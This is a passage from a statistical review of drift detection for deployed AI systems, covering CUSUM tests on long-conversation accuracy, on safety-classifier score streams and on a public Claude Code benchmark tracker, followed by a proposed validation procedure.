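In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) created 100-turn conversations in which a model had to keep track of something, such as the stock in several warehouses. Each turn changed the situation and asked a question with one correct answer. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions became harder or easier at scheduled turns in 18 of each model's 30 conversations, and the difficulty stayed the same in the other 12.

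When the models were given the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. No detector could establish a normal level because accuracy was falling from the start. Şenol therefore tested the detectors on a second version, in which a program gave the model a correct summary of the situation at every turn. Accuracy then stayed high and changed mainly with question difficulty.

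Şenol developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to Llama and Gemma. The rule detected a scheduled change within the required 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma.

The rule's design caused part of the failure. It used the average of the latest 20 answers and ignored the first 20 of those averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. In many conversations, the first change came after turn 33. A later analysis removed this delay by comparing individual answers with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30. It detected changes in 13 of 18 conversations with GPT-4o-mini, 14 with Llama and 15 with Gemma.

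These later results are much better, but they are a less reliable guide to future performance because Şenol designed the analysis after seeing the first one fail. The alarm threshold also came from GPT-4o-mini and worked less well on Llama. In the 12 conversations per model without a scheduled change, it caused no false alarms for GPT-4o-mini but three for Llama. With so few conversations, Llama's underlying false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. An operator should reset the threshold for each new model.

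A single conversation gives little information, only one right or wrong answer per turn. Şenol simulated a fall from an accuracy of 80% and measured how large it had to be for an 80% chance of detection within 33 turns. With one conversation, the fall had to be about 50 percentage points. Combining the answers from six conversations at each turn reduced this to 20 points, and combining 18 reduced it to 10. In pooled data from real conversations with Llama and Gemma, CUSUM detected the changes in all three scenarios. However, each model had only two pooled series without a change, and CUSUM raised a false alarm on one of Gemma's.

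The study also shows why correctly naming the metrics that moved may not be enough. Several of Şenol's metrics did not require the correct answer. Stability measured how similar the model's repeated answers were, and coherence measured whether its reasoning was free of contradictions. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% in the full conversations, stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A dashboard without an accuracy metric might have shown a small improvement in stability while the model was getting most answers wrong.

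### CUSUM on a safety classifier

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested CUSUM on a different kind of metric, the score a safety classifier gives each prompt for how likely it is to be harmful. Leong simulated a stream of harmless prompts in which reworded harmful ones began to appear, and measured how many prompts passed before an alarm. Leong compared CUSUM with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the latest 100 scores.

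| | CUSUM | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harmful share detected at least 80% of the time | 4% | 20% |
| Average delay at that share | 931 prompts | 365 prompts |
| Average delay when 12% are harmful | 88 prompts | 1,421 prompts |

When 12% of prompts were harmful, CUSUM detected the change in every stream, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it in 55% of them. But when only 4% were harmful, about 37 harmful prompts would pass before CUSUM raised an alarm.

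The simulation favoured all the detectors by starting them at the moment of the change. The scores after the change were simulated from a truncated normal distribution fitted to real scores. Leong used 50 streams without a change to set each threshold and 20 streams with a change for each share, although the preregistered plan had called for 500 and 100.

The false-alarm rate of about 5% applies to streams of 5,000 prompts. A service that receives a million prompts a day would go through 200 such streams, so it could expect about ten false alarms a day. It would need a much higher threshold, which would lengthen detection delays.

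A more serious problem appeared when Leong varied the harmless traffic by mixing in creative writing, code and longer conversations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and resetting its threshold on the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate approached 100% in one run but was 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment, compared with 6.1% before the mixing. Leong could not reconcile the two results and does not claim that CUSUM can handle varied traffic.

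One possible explanation is that the new harmless traffic raised the average score by more than CUSUM's allowance in one run and by less in the other, but nobody has checked this. Until someone does, an operator should not rely on the 4% result for live traffic.

The tests by Li, by Helm and colleagues and by Farran also relied on artificial changes.

### A daily tracker of coding agents

MarginLab's public tracker is much closer to the running example. It measures how well Claude Code performs on SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software tasks for coding agents. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs the tasks in the ordinary command-line product, so it can detect changes to both the product and the model. It also records cost, running time, the amount of text and the number of tool calls.

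In January 2026, users discussed the tracker on the forum Hacker News. A copy of the discussion on frontpage begins with a report of a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month, from a baseline of 58% to an average of 54% over 655 runs. The running example has the same pass rates and the same number of daily tasks, 50.

MarginLab's method, as quoted by users in the discussion, treats every task as an independent pass or fail and calculates 95% confidence intervals for the daily, weekly and monthly pass rates. With 655 independent runs, the standard error is about 1.9 points. If the baseline of 58% is exactly right, a 4-point drop is 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

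But the baseline is also an estimate. If it came from another 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points and the drop would no longer be significant. For a 4-point drop to be significant, the baseline would need at least 5,000 runs, which would take more than three months at 50 a day. The chart began only on 8 January, and the model it tracked, Opus 4.5, came out in late November.

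MarginLab's later limits seem to have the same problem. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives them as ±13.8 points for 50 runs, ±4.8 for 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400. At a pass rate of 58%, the uncertainty in the new runs alone is ±13.7, ±5.2 and ±2.6 points, so these limits leave little or no room for error in the baseline.

The tracker also tests for a change repeatedly. The 655 runs amount to about 13 days of testing. If someone checks the growing average after each day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 21%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a limit of about 2.6 standard errors.

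| Assumptions | Size of the drop in standard errors | Limit for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exact baseline, one test | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Baseline from 655 runs, one test | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Exact baseline, a test after each of 13 days | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The betting method from the previous section gives a similar result. If the operator had known the baseline exactly and had bet from the first of the 655 runs on a fall to 54%, one unit of money would have grown to about eight. An alarm with a 5% limit on false alarms requires it to reach 20. The tracker also reports daily and weekly changes, and each adds to the chance of a false alarm.

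These calculations could be too strict if the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks. Suppose Claude Code always passes 20 of them, always fails 12 and passes each of the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but the daily standard deviation is 4.2 points instead of 7. The drop would then be 3.4 standard errors with an exact baseline and 2.4 with a baseline from 655 runs. But if server load affects all the tasks on a given day, the daily standard deviation will be larger than the one calculated with the simple formula. The scatter of the daily scores during a stable period would show which formula to use.

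The reported drop is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show that Claude Code got worse. In the same discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier coding benchmark, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Running each task five times would give 1,500 attempts a day. If those attempts were independent, a 4-point drop on a single day would be about three standard errors. The recommended schedule would require at least 30 times as many attempts.

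Claude Code did have a fault during this period. A member of its team wrote that Anthropic introduced the problem on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. This does not confirm the monthly drop. A 4-point fall over 655 runs means about 26 fewer passes, and three days provide only 150 runs, so the fault would have had to lower the pass rate by about 17 points on those days to explain the whole fall.

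### Testing the whole procedure

None of these studies used wild binary segmentation on dozens of metrics from a deployed AI system and then checked whether it correctly identified which ones had changed. A company with detailed logs and access to its old releases could run this test.

1. Collect 40 daily metrics over a long period, together with a complete log of releases, rollbacks, and changes to prompts, judges and test sets.
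2. Use one part of the record to choose the thresholds and all other settings, and do not change them afterwards.
3. Replay known releases and rollbacks from the rest of the record, without giving the method their dates.
4. Add changes of known size to stable periods, and leave some of those periods unchanged.
5. Record the delay before each alarm, the number of false alarms, the error in each estimated date, and which metrics the method correctly or wrongly names.

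The company should test the live detector, wild binary segmentation and the attribution method together, because an error in the estimated date of a change can affect which metrics the attribution method identifies. The test should also include several models, since Şenol's rule worked much less well on models it was not developed for.

Rollbacks are especially useful for checking whether a method detects real effects. If a release lowers the pass rate and lengthens answers, rolling it back should reverse both changes. A method that flags the same metrics both times, with opposite signs, is probably detecting a real effect. The Claude Code episode provides three such pairs of release and rollback dates. Anthropic has already used some of the faults from that episode in a similar way, by running its automated code reviewer on the code changes that caused them.

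Past releases alone are not enough, because the company may not know which metrics they affected. Adding artificial changes solves this, and the simplest way is to alter the recorded results. Turning a random 7% of passes into failures lowers a pass rate from 58% to 54% while leaving most of the record's weekly pattern and autocorrelation in place. But related metrics, such as answer length, would not change as they would with a real fault.

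A more realistic test is to send some tasks to a version that the company has deliberately made worse, for example by reducing its reasoning effort. If that version's pass rate is 20 points lower, sending it a fifth of the tasks lowers the overall pass rate by 4 points. The company can measure the effect on every metric beforehand by running both versions on thousands of tasks. It should try changes that affect one, three and 20 metrics, and changes that last four days as well as 90. Otherwise, the test could favour a method that suits one kind of change.

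False alarms are the hardest part to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that a method's false-alarm rate is below 5% takes at least 59 independent stable records, even if the method raises no alarms in any of them. At 180 days per record, that is 29 years of data. The company could create more records by rearranging blocks of days from a shorter stable period, but these would repeat the same few unusual weeks. Measuring the family-wise error rate to within two percentage points would take about 450 independent records, so most of these would also have to be artificial.

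The test also needs a simple baseline. For every release in the log, the operator could compare each metric's average before and after, and apply Holm's correction. If this identifies the same changes and the same metrics, wild binary segmentation is worth adding only for changes missing from the log, such as a misconfigured server or an unannounced update by the provider.
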